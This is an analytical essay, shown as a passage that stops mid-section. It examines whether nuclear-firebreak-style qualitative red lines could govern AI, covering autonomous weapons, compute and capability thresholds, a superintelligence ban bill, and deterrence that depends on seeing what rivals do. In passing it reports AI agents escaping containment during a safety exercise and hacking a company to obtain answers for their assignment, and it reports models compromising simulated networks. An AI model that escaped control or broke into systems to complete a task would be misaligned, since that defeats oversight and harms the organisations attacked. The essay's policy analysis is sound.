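# Can qualitative thresholds hold for AI? Limits of the nuclear firebreak analogy

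## What the nuclear firebreak is and why people apply it to AI

In nuclear strategy, the firebreak is the recognised gap between conventional and nuclear weapons. It is meant to stop a conventional war from becoming a nuclear one, much as a strip of bare ground stops a forest fire. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, even though nuclear-armed states have since fought many wars and lost some of them. The gap can be wide or narrow. Watts (2013), in *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*, calls it wide in a country whose leaders are very reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

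Some scientists, politicians and campaigners want a similar line in artificial intelligence. Candidates include bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every cognitive field, and on weapons that select and attack people without further human action. The nuclear example is attractive because rivals who agreed on very little kept to that line throughout the Cold War, even though no treaty between them required it.

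### Why "none" works as a limit and "only small ones" does not

The standard explanation comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between adversaries. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) argues that nuclear weapons are different by convention, because people treat them as different and expect everyone else to do the same. Destructiveness alone cannot separate every nuclear weapon from every conventional one, since by the end of the Eisenhower administration engineers could build nuclear weapons with less explosive yield than the largest conventional bombs. A small nuclear depth charge aimed at a submarine in mid-ocean would do less damage than many ordinary air raids, but governments would still see it primarily as a nuclear weapon.

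That leaves the question of why the convention settled on zero. Armies in the middle of a war can rarely sit down to draft rules about yields and targets, so each side has to guess which limit the other will respect. What they need is a focal point, Schelling's term for an option so conspicuous that parties can settle on it without negotiating. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, which first came out in 1960, Schelling (1980) turned the problem into a game. Several people, who cannot communicate, each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may restrict size, targets, frequency, who gets to use them, or anything else, and they may also write "no limit" or "no weapons at all". If everyone writes the same thing, everyone wins a prize. Schelling predicted that anyone who wrote something elaborate would find few partners or none. (This was a conjecture, not an experimental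 result, and he granted that the game does not prove which limits would be stable.)

"Only small ones" is a poor limit because yield varies continuously, so there is no more reason to draw the line at one kiloton than at two. The same goes for distances from villages or degrees of desperation. A workable limit therefore has to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous." Schelling put this more bluntly in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" A discrete limit also makes any breach dramatic. Whoever breaks it risks the two sides finding no other limit to fall back on, and fear of that outcome helps enforce the limit.

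Qualitative thresholds have also limited conventional war. In the Korean War, Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched down at North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, because the unwritten rule was that raids started from North Korea and the United States left airbases in China alone. The touchdown had no military value, but it kept both sides within a limit that both could recognise.

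Supporters of the firebreak opposed even the neutron bomb, a design for a very small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, at distances where its blast and heat are comparatively moderate. They argued, in the early 1960s and again under President Carter, that commanders would feel tempted to use it where other nuclear weapons were off limits, and that its use would blur the firebreak. Opponents of "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for digging canals and harbours, made similar arguments. In the 1970s someone proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, and Schelling recalled arms controllers dismissing the idea without argument. Holding a line of this kind means also giving up the harmless and useful things beyond it, though in the case of nuclear explosives little was lost.

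### How the line came about

The line between nuclear and conventional weapons did not exist in 1945. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005), which traces the line's history, reports that about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings. The US Air Force added the bomb to its existing plans for bombing cities. President Truman, however, treated it differently from other weapons, giving custody to a civilian commission instead of the military. In 1948 a United Nations body created the category "weapons of mass destruction", which grouped atomic weapons with chemical and biological ones and separated them from conventional weapons.

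The Eisenhower administration then tried to erase the distinction. In February 1953, during the Korean War, Eisenhower told his National Security Council that the United States should consider using tactical atomic weapons against Chinese and North Korean forces around Kaesong. At the same meeting his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to break down what he called the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. By October Dulles was speaking of the need to "remove the taboo", and official policy came to treat nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". In 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else."

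Schelling read these statements as exhortation more than decision, and he may be right about Eisenhower's intentions. But Tannenwald documents that in December 1954 NATO adopted a policy of first use of tactical nuclear weapons against a conventional Soviet attack, and that the United States shipped large numbers of these weapons to Europe.

The campaign failed mostly because of public opinion. Hydrogen bomb tests from 1954 onwards scattered radioactive fallout around the world, and a protest movement against them grew in North America, Western Europe and Japan. In 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion was not ready to accept nuclear weapons in local wars. A year later Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed his administration's course. The nuclear powers stopped testing for a time in 1958 and banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963. Meanwhile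 the Kennedy administration pressed NATO to build up conventional forces so that it could fight in Europe without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union officially denied that a non-nuclear war there was possible, yet it spent heavily on aircraft for dropping conventional bombs, which would have been useful only in such a war. Schelling counted this conventional build-up on both sides as arms control that neither side admitted to.

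In September 1964 President Johnson used the record of non-use as an argument against using nuclear weapons. "For 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another," he said, and to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order." The 19 years impressed Schelling more than anything else in the speech. Johnson spoke as though the nuclear powers had built up something valuable that a single use would destroy. It is unclear whether one use would have destroyed it. Schelling asked whether Nixon would have held back from using the bomb in Vietnam if Truman had used it in Korea, and answered that nobody knows, because its use in Korea might have deepened the horror of nuclear weapons or shown that they worked.

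A recent AI experiment offers some odd support for the view that the line is a convention rather than a consequence of strategic logic. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier language models through simulated nuclear crises. The models kept a firebreak, but they placed it between tactical and strategic nuclear use, and treated the smaller weapons as manageable escalation. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this from their training data, since Cold War strategists wrote a great deal about usable tactical weapons. If so, they learned something close to Dulles's position.

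### Why states have held to it

Scholars offer competing explanations for the non-use of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald argues that states abstain partly because of a nuclear taboo, by which she means the belief that nuclear use is illegitimate, rather than the behaviour of non-use or a legal rule. The taboo grew through pressure from social movements, states' attempts to discredit their rivals' weapons, the choices of individual leaders, and the repetition of non-use itself. Her best evidence is that the United States, the most powerful nuclear state, tried to overcome the taboo throughout the 1950s and failed. She also argues from timing, since the stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had appeared.

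Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, see little in the non-use of nuclear weapons beyond prudence. T. V. Paul takes a middle position. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that he prefers to call non-use a "tradition", which is weaker than a taboo. Fear of retaliation explains much, but not all, of the US-Soviet record. Schelling pointed out that most of the famous cases of restraint involved an enemy without nuclear weapons, as in Vietnam, or in Afghanistan, where the Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat. A rationalist can reply that the enemy might have had a nuclear patron, or that leaders feared setting a precedent that would later hurt them, and these explanations are hard to rule out.

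Goddard and Larkin (2025) argue in *Nuclear Shibboleths* that the usual "rational" and "moral" explanations are too coarse. States may fear retaliation because of the damage it would do or because they believe it will come. They may object morally to nuclear weapons as such or only to killing civilians. Norms can also change, because people argue over which one applies. These differences matter for an accurate, low-yield nuclear weapon that would kill few civilians. If states hold back because of high costs or civilian deaths, they would have less reason not to use it. If they object to anything nuclear, or their leaders firmly expect retaliation, they would still hold back. If norms are always open to argument, the outcome depends on who wins the argument.

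Survey experiments have not settled the matter. Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical nuclear strike on al-Qaeda and found little sign of a moral barrier. Later work with Janina Dill found similar attitudes in France, Britain and Israel. People preferred conventional weapons, other things being equal, but supported nuclear ones when they were more effective, though support fell as civilian deaths rose. Carpenter and Montgomery reran the American experiment with added questions about law and ethics, and found that norms against targeting civilians did constrain opinion. These results make it hard to believe that ordinary people find nuclear use unthinkable, but they are weaker evidence about presidents, who would have to give the order.

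The firebreak may also be weaker than its record suggests. *AI Arms and Influence* raises the problem of survivorship bias, since the only crises available for study ended without nuclear use. In 2013, Watts thought the firebreak was narrowing in Russia, Pakistan and India, and that nuclear use within ten or twenty years was becoming more likely. No such use has occurred so far, though his twenty-year period runs until 2033.

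How to build a similar threshold for AI depends on which of these explanations is correct. If the threat of retaliation prevented nuclear use, an AI threshold needs a penalty that rivals find credible. If the taboo prevented it, AI needs widespread revulsion, which in the nuclear case took Hiroshima, fallout and more than a decade of campaigning. If the objection was to civilian deaths, a ban on autonomous weapons might last only until the weapons became accurate enough to spare civilians. And if the nuclear threshold held mainly because it had already lasted so long, a new AI threshold would lack that support.

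### Use and possession

The firebreak is a line against using nuclear weapons, and it does not limit how many a state may build. While it held, the United States and the Soviet Union built a combined arsenal of more than 30,000 strategic weapons. Limits on possession and testing come from treaties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states may keep nuclear weapons pending disarmament, and the other members may not acquire them.

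Limits on possessing and testing nuclear weapons can strengthen the convention against using them. Schelling thought the best argument for a comprehensive test ban was symbolic, because ratification by nearly 200 states would reinforce that convention. But limits on possession have held less well than the convention on use, which has not been broken since 1945. Non-proliferation has done better than most experts expected, yet Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have all built nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that, without new restraints, the American and Russian arsenals could grow for the first time in decades. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that some arms control treaties collapsed as more countries gained access to the technology.

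Proposals for AI "red lines", stated limits on building or using AI that must not be crossed, mix two types of limit. A guide on the OECD's website describes prohibitions on use, under which nobody may deploy a system for surveillance, for example, even if the system is capable of it. The guide treats limits on how AI systems behave as a separate type. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives examples of these, such as never helping anyone develop weapons of mass destruction.

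Three candidates come up most often in comparisons with nuclear weapons:

- **Autonomous weapons.** The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed", words that Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* quotes. This can be a line on use, like the firebreak, though autonomy comes in degrees: Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* gives the example of drones that a human flies until they switch to autonomous mode near the target.
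- **Superintelligence, or AI that improves itself.** Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants states to prohibit the development of superintelligence, in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, wants the same. A group of scientists, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, would forbid any AI system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
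- **Human control of nuclear launch.** US law calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.

The superintelligence proposals are the most ambitious, and they would limit development. They resemble nuclear non-proliferation and test bans much more than the firebreak. Yet a global prohibition sounds achievable mostly because of the success of nuclear non-use. The IDAIS statement says that "Humanity again needs to coordinate," and it matters a great deal whether "again" refers to non-use or to limits on development.

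Browne gives a serious reason for drawing the line at development. He argues that a superintelligent system, unlike an instrument such as a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. A warhead can sit in a silo for decades while its owners keep to a rule against using it. If he is right, nobody could keep a superintelligence in reserve that way, and a rule about use would come too late. This argument supports limiting development, but it is not evidence that such a limit would hold. Browne does not rest his case on the nuclear record, which he attributes partly to luck.

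### What the comparison can and cannot do

Experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence with the birth of nuclear weapons, as the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The tradition of non-use has no category of its own. The works mostly cover secrecy in the 1940s, failed plans for international control, deterrence, inspections and reactor safety.

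Critics of the analogy say that the two technologies are too different. AI is a general-purpose technology, much of it is software, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that we can learn from an analogy even when the two cases are not closely similar. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts for describing AI rivalry, and its failures serve as warnings. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Governments once discussed plans this radical, which makes radical plans for AI easier to take seriously.

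That is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, but it does not cover the firebreak analogy, which is used to predict that a sharp line in AI could hold because a sharp nuclear line has held. This prediction requires the two cases to be similar in whatever respects kept the nuclear line in place. The argument has four premises. If all of them are true of an AI line, the nuclear record is a reason to expect that line to hold. If any is false, the line may still be worth drawing, but it will need other support.

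1. **The line marks a difference in kind.** Any nuclear weapon counts, whatever its yield, so nobody has to haggle over amounts.
2. **Everyone can see a crossing.** A nuclear explosion in war is unmistakable, while limits on arsenals need inspectors and satellites.
3. **Each party does better by holding to the line if the others hold to it.** Dulles doubted this for the United States; Johnson did not.
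4. **A record of restraint strengthens the line.** Johnson had 19 years to point to, and his successors have had more.

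## Drawing a line through gradual growth in capability

AI systems improve gradually, and at different speeds on different tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking skill by the length of the tasks they can finish reliably on their own, counted in the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's estimates that this length was doubling every eight months as of November 2025 and every 4.7 months as of February 2026. A curve like this has no natural stopping place. A ban on models that can finish ten-hour tasks is no easier to justify than a ban at eight hours or twelve, and Schelling made the same complaint about kilotons. If this objection is right, premise 1 is false for AI, and any line will be an arbitrary point on a scale.

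### Explosive yield is continuous too

This objection would also have ruled out the nuclear firebreak. In 1961 the US Army fielded the Davy Crockett, a nuclear projectile that a small crew could fire from a recoilless gun. Its yield was between 10 and 20 tons of TNT, roughly a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's. The GBU-43/B, a conventional bomb that the United States dropped on a tunnel complex in Afghanistan in 2017, has a yield of about 11 tons, and Russia claims 44 tons for a conventional bomb it tested in 2007. The yields of nuclear and conventional weapons therefore overlap. Yet nobody thought the 2017 strike had breached the firebreak, although using a Davy Crockett with the same blast would have ended the tradition of non-use.

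The line held because it depended on the kind of weapon rather than the size of the explosion. A bomb either works by a nuclear chain reaction or it doesn't, and governments already sorted weapons that way. It also helped that the category matched something people feared, since even the Davy Crockett's radiation would have killed at greater distances than its blast. A sharp line is therefore compatible with gradual growth in destructive power, provided that some other property is either present or absent and correlates reasonably well with the danger.

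Such a property is hard to find in AI. The category "AI" is itself too unclear to serve as the line. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) points out that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas" because people disagree about which technologies qualify, and compares it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. The dangerous abilities also have no distinct ingredient. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. An engineer cannot accidentally build a fission bomb while improving conventional explosives, but a company that makes its model better at writing software may also make it better at cyberattacks.

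People base the remaining kinds of lines on what a machine may decide, how much computation went into it, how it scores on a test, or how a statute defines it.

### Autonomous weapons

The human role in deciding to attack shrinks by stages, even though the absence of a human decision sounds like a difference in kind. A soldier may pick out one ship and fire a missile that homes in on it, or may send a drone to circle an area and attack any radar it detects. Weapons also differ in how long they operate, how large an area they cover, what they attack, and whether anyone can call them off.

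The hard case is a ship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980. Its radar detects and tracks incoming missiles, and in automatic mode the gun fires without anyone approving the shot, since the crew would have only seconds to react. That makes Phalanx an autonomous weapon, and hardly anyone wants to ban it. A treaty could exempt defensive weapons, or weapons aimed at objects instead of people, but neither exemption is clean. During an exercise in 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target. (Both crew members ejected and survived.)

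How much does this fuzziness matter? Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times onwards and sorted the reasons for success or failure under two headings. The first is desirability, which weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, meaning the suffering it causes, its indiscriminate effects, or its tendency to destabilise. The second is feasibility, which depends on whether states can

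- agree clearly on what they are giving up,
- comply in practice,
- check on each other, and
- get by with few participants.

They call clarity essential. Complete bans, such as those on poison gas and blinding lasers, have mostly succeeded. Rules that allowed aircraft and submarines to attack some targets but not others collapsed in wartime. Small gaps in wording also matter. Before the First World War, states had banned only gas delivered by projectiles, and Germany released its chlorine at Ypres from canisters.

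The historical record doesn't clearly separate the effect of a ban's clarity from the effect of the weapon's usefulness, though. Aircraft and submarines were enormously useful, and Scharre and Lamberth observe that many successful bans cover weapons that were not especially effective. Perhaps states would have broken a clear ban on bombers just as quickly. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions are also less simple than they appear, since they ban the weapons outright but leave the awkward exceptions to the definitions. Drafters of an autonomous weapons treaty could exempt Phalanx in the same way.

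The other criteria seem less favorable to such a treaty. Autonomy has high military value because it lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. People disagree about whether it is horrible, since its defenders expect fewer mistakes and its opponents object to a machine deciding to kill at all. And drones are cheap, so many states would have to join.

A more promising model is the ban on blinding lasers. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that it prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but sets no limit on a laser's power. States could similarly ban weapons designed to pick out human beings as targets, without having to settle how much autonomy is too much, and Phalanx would be legal. But armies gave up very little under the laser ban, because they could go on using "dazzlers" that blind temporarily,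 and they would have to give up far more under a ban on autonomous attacks against infantry.

Lamberth and Scharre also describe the blunter option of prohibiting all small armed drones, whatever software they run. This is closest in spirit to the firebreak, since it bans even the harmless cases to get a line nobody has to interpret. It would have been easier to propose before armies began using such drones in huge numbers.

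Diplomats have not yet begun to choose among these options. The UN-backed talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. UN Secretary-General Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them before the convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

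*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed through its last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account is partisan, but it is detailed. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol. By Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", and later to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At around two in the morning, the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed.

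On this account, the text failed because Russia and the United States did not want to commit themselves to rules, and a sharper definition of autonomy would probably not have changed their minds. The outcome is therefore poor evidence that no line can be drawn around autonomous weapons, though states have yet to agree on one.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers who want an unambiguous line in AI have usually based it on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as presenting systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer has extra duties such as testing and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its line at 10²⁶. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a federal bill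 that also uses 10²⁶ and aims to cover only the most advanced models.

These thresholds are precise, but they are quantitative in exactly the way Schelling warned about. Both are round powers of ten, which gives them a little of the conspicuousness of a focal point, and yet Brussels and Sacramento still chose numbers a factor of ten apart. (They were writing separate laws and not trying to match, so this is only a loose illustration of his game.)

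A deeper problem is that the same number means something different each year. As researchers find better training methods, the amount of computation needed for a given capability falls. Suppose that a capability costs 10²⁶ operations today and that efficiency improves threefold a year:

| Time from now | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
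| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

So if a model only just met California's threshold, an equally capable successor would fall below the European threshold in a little over two years.

Threefold a year is close to the published estimates. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. Across that range, the capability in the example could require anywhere from 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. Lamberth and Scharre cite a similar rate for image recognition, with a halving every nine months between 2012 and 2021. Neither estimate covers the last two years, in which AI systems have taken on a growing share of AI research, so the present rate may well be higher.

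Legislators can lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction covers more ordinary models along with the worrying ones. They may also be slow to act. Under the federal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The threshold also applies only to training. Lamberth and Scharre stress that using a finished model takes far less computation than training it, and that people can adapt a model to a new purpose without repeating the original training.

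Numerical limits can still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to complicated arms treaties for years, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest they could do so because only two parties had to agree and the rules governed what they built in peacetime, when there was less pressure to defect. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped the yield of underground tests at 150 kilotons, and the two sides broadly observed the cap despite American accusations of cheating. Limits on AI development would also be peacetime rules that governments had time to negotiate, so governments would need a qualitative threshold less than armies in the middle of a war do. But while 150 kilotons was the same explosion in 1990 as in 1974, the capability that a given amount of compute can produce changes over time. A compute limit would therefore need a standing procedure for revising it, as tax brackets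 do, and could not stay fixed like a firebreak.

### Capability thresholds

If computation is a poor stand-in for danger, regulators could try to measure the danger directly. Direct tests provide some evidence that AI does not always improve smoothly. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, going from no successes to success in every completed run within about one generation of models looks like a jump.

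Finer measurements make the same progress look more gradual. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking challenges graded by difficulty. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the "elite" class. These gains are big, but they lie along a scale. An earlier AISI test network, which simulates a 32-step attack, shows both a threshold being crossed and gradual progress. AISI records that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

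Some of this is simple arithmetic, because a modest, steady gain in reliability can turn an attack that nearly always fails into one that usually works. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model must get every one right and has the same, independent chance of success at each. A model that is 90% reliable per step will complete the attack about 3% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 72% of the time. Real attacks are easier than this, since a model can retry a failed step.

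The jump is more than an artefact of scoring, because a company whose network has fallen cares about the complete attack, not the average number of steps. Abrupt changes in what AI can accomplish do happen, and AISI itself refers to the recent "jumps" that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 delivered. But the nuclear line had the further advantage that everyone could name it in advance. Where a jump occurs in AI depends on the length of the attack, the state of the defences and the model's starting access. With active defenders on the network, the change from "never" to "always" might have come one or two models later, or in stages.

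Even a fixed test leaves room for argument. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results from ARC Prize, the test's organiser, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A treaty that prohibited models scoring above 90% would have prohibited this one under the adapted setup but not the standard one. The parties could agree on a setup beforehand, but if they chose the standard one, they would underestimate what the model can do when someone prepares it well.

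Companies that write capability thresholds in words run into the same difficulty. OpenAI classes a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, among other things, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. This wording doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how hardened they must be. Before releasing Astra, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. AISI later judged that its own result supported a "Critical" rating for both Astra models. A threshold this vague is reasonable for a safety process, in which doubt can itself trigger precautions, but between rivals it would invite endless dispute about whether it had been crossed.

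### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A legislature could try to ban superintelligence directly, without relying on measurements. Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill to do this in September 2026, but it has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violators and likens this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their definition of superintelligence covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

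This is a much lower bar than surpassing humans in nearly every cognitive field, because a system only has to match them, and only across a broad range of tasks. It also differs from the aim in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which is to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". A system could match people at most office work and remain controllable, or have narrower abilities and still escape control.

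The bill also bans less capable systems, which it calls "precursors". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Reason objects that the ban would cover AI that leading companies have already built. Its best evidence is a press release in which the bill's sponsors say today's models have both abilities.

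The facts support the objection. For hacking, the AISI and Irregular results are enough to show this. Sanders also cited an incident, described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. For research, Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI use in research and development. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating is debatable, but the clause is hard to read in a way that excludes the leading models.

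Whether this is a flaw depends on what the line is for. The sponsors also want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules, so they may be content for the ban to cover current systems. Supporters of the nuclear firebreak also accepted an overbroad line when they opposed neutron bombs and nuclear explosions for digging canals. But nobody had crossed their line since 1945, and they gave up little to defend it. A ban on precursors would put several companies in violation from the start and take away products that people use every day. Applying the phrase "could lead to" also requires a forecast, about which experts disagree, whereas a chain reaction is a physical property of the device.

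Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, AI that designs and builds better AI. Recursive self-improvement is closer to a difference in kind, but the existing bill uses the term only once, without defining it. The human role in AI research is also shrinking gradually, much as it has in weapons. Explicit human approval, the condition in the IDAIS statement, is a better criterion because a person either gave it or did not. But approval would have to involve more than an engineer clicking "accept" on changes that nobody has time to read.

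## Detecting and verifying that a line has been crossed

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Over the following days and weeks, American and British weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive debris from the explosion. According to the Modern War Institute essay that compares superintelligence with the bomb, even this did not convince some senior officials in Washington, who "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that the American monopoly was over. They changed their minds only after seeing other intelligence.

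The filters detected a test, which is a step towards possession. The use of a nuclear weapon in war would be obvious without them, so premise 2, that everyone can see a crossing, is very secure for the firebreak itself. Possession is less clear. A state that tests a weapon reveals its progress, but Israel has never openly tested one or admitted to having one.

The essay argues that superintelligence is unlikely to produce an equivalent signal. According to the essay, neither side's intelligence will probably be good enough to tell when a rival has reached the threshold, or when AI has begun to improve itself in earnest. People may also accept only gradually that superintelligence exists, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence. The essay's examples of past surprises are Sputnik in 1957 and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sputnik is an odd choice, because it was unmistakable once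 in orbit. DeepSeek fits better, because the surprise in January 2025 was how cheaply it had trained a strong model, and outsiders learned this mostly from what the company published.

### Sabotage depends on noticing in time

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction. It depends heavily on seeing what a rival is doing. If a state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres if necessary. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM the sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes, so noticing too late is as bad as not noticing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the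 other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) casts doubt on whether states could see enough of a rival's AI development to know that a line had been crossed. Spies can count chips and data centres, but satellite photographs don't show better algorithms. Development is spread over many laboratories, a breakthrough may come faster than anyone can report it, and spying to monitor a rival's models is hard to distinguish from spying to steal them.

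False alarms and missed warnings would both be dangerous. Suppose Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is close to superintelligence, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. Sabotage would then start a conflict over a threat that didn't exist. If Washington missed a powerful new model design, it would fail to act at all. A government that fears missing something will tend to strike early, and a rival that knows this has a reason to strike even earlier.

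Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal at least includes transparency measures and talks about red lines. They also name a specific line, "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. They cite projections that superintelligence would take months to years to follow, which would give rivals time to act. And they deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems interested in finding out how destructive is sufficient. (They do concede that "AGI" would be too vague a trigger.)

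Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia is deterred. But he observes that the United States could expand its computing capacity and training runs in steps so small that none prompts China to intervene. He estimates a chance of about 25% that these dynamics slow AI development by six months or more, and visibility is only one of his several reasons.

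Hendrycks and Khoja are right that vague threats can deter, but that isn't enough to support premise 2. A vague threat works by keeping a rival well away from wherever the line might be. A firebreak also has to reassure both sides during a crisis that the line still holds. If Beijing believes that recursion has begun in an American laboratory and Washington sincerely believes it hasn't, Beijing will see sabotage as self-defence and Washington will see it as an unprovoked attack. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the laboratory's engineers are directing the research or just watching it.

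### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was one of several cases in 2026 in which AI models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Many people would want a red line to forbid this. Who could see that these break-ins had happened?

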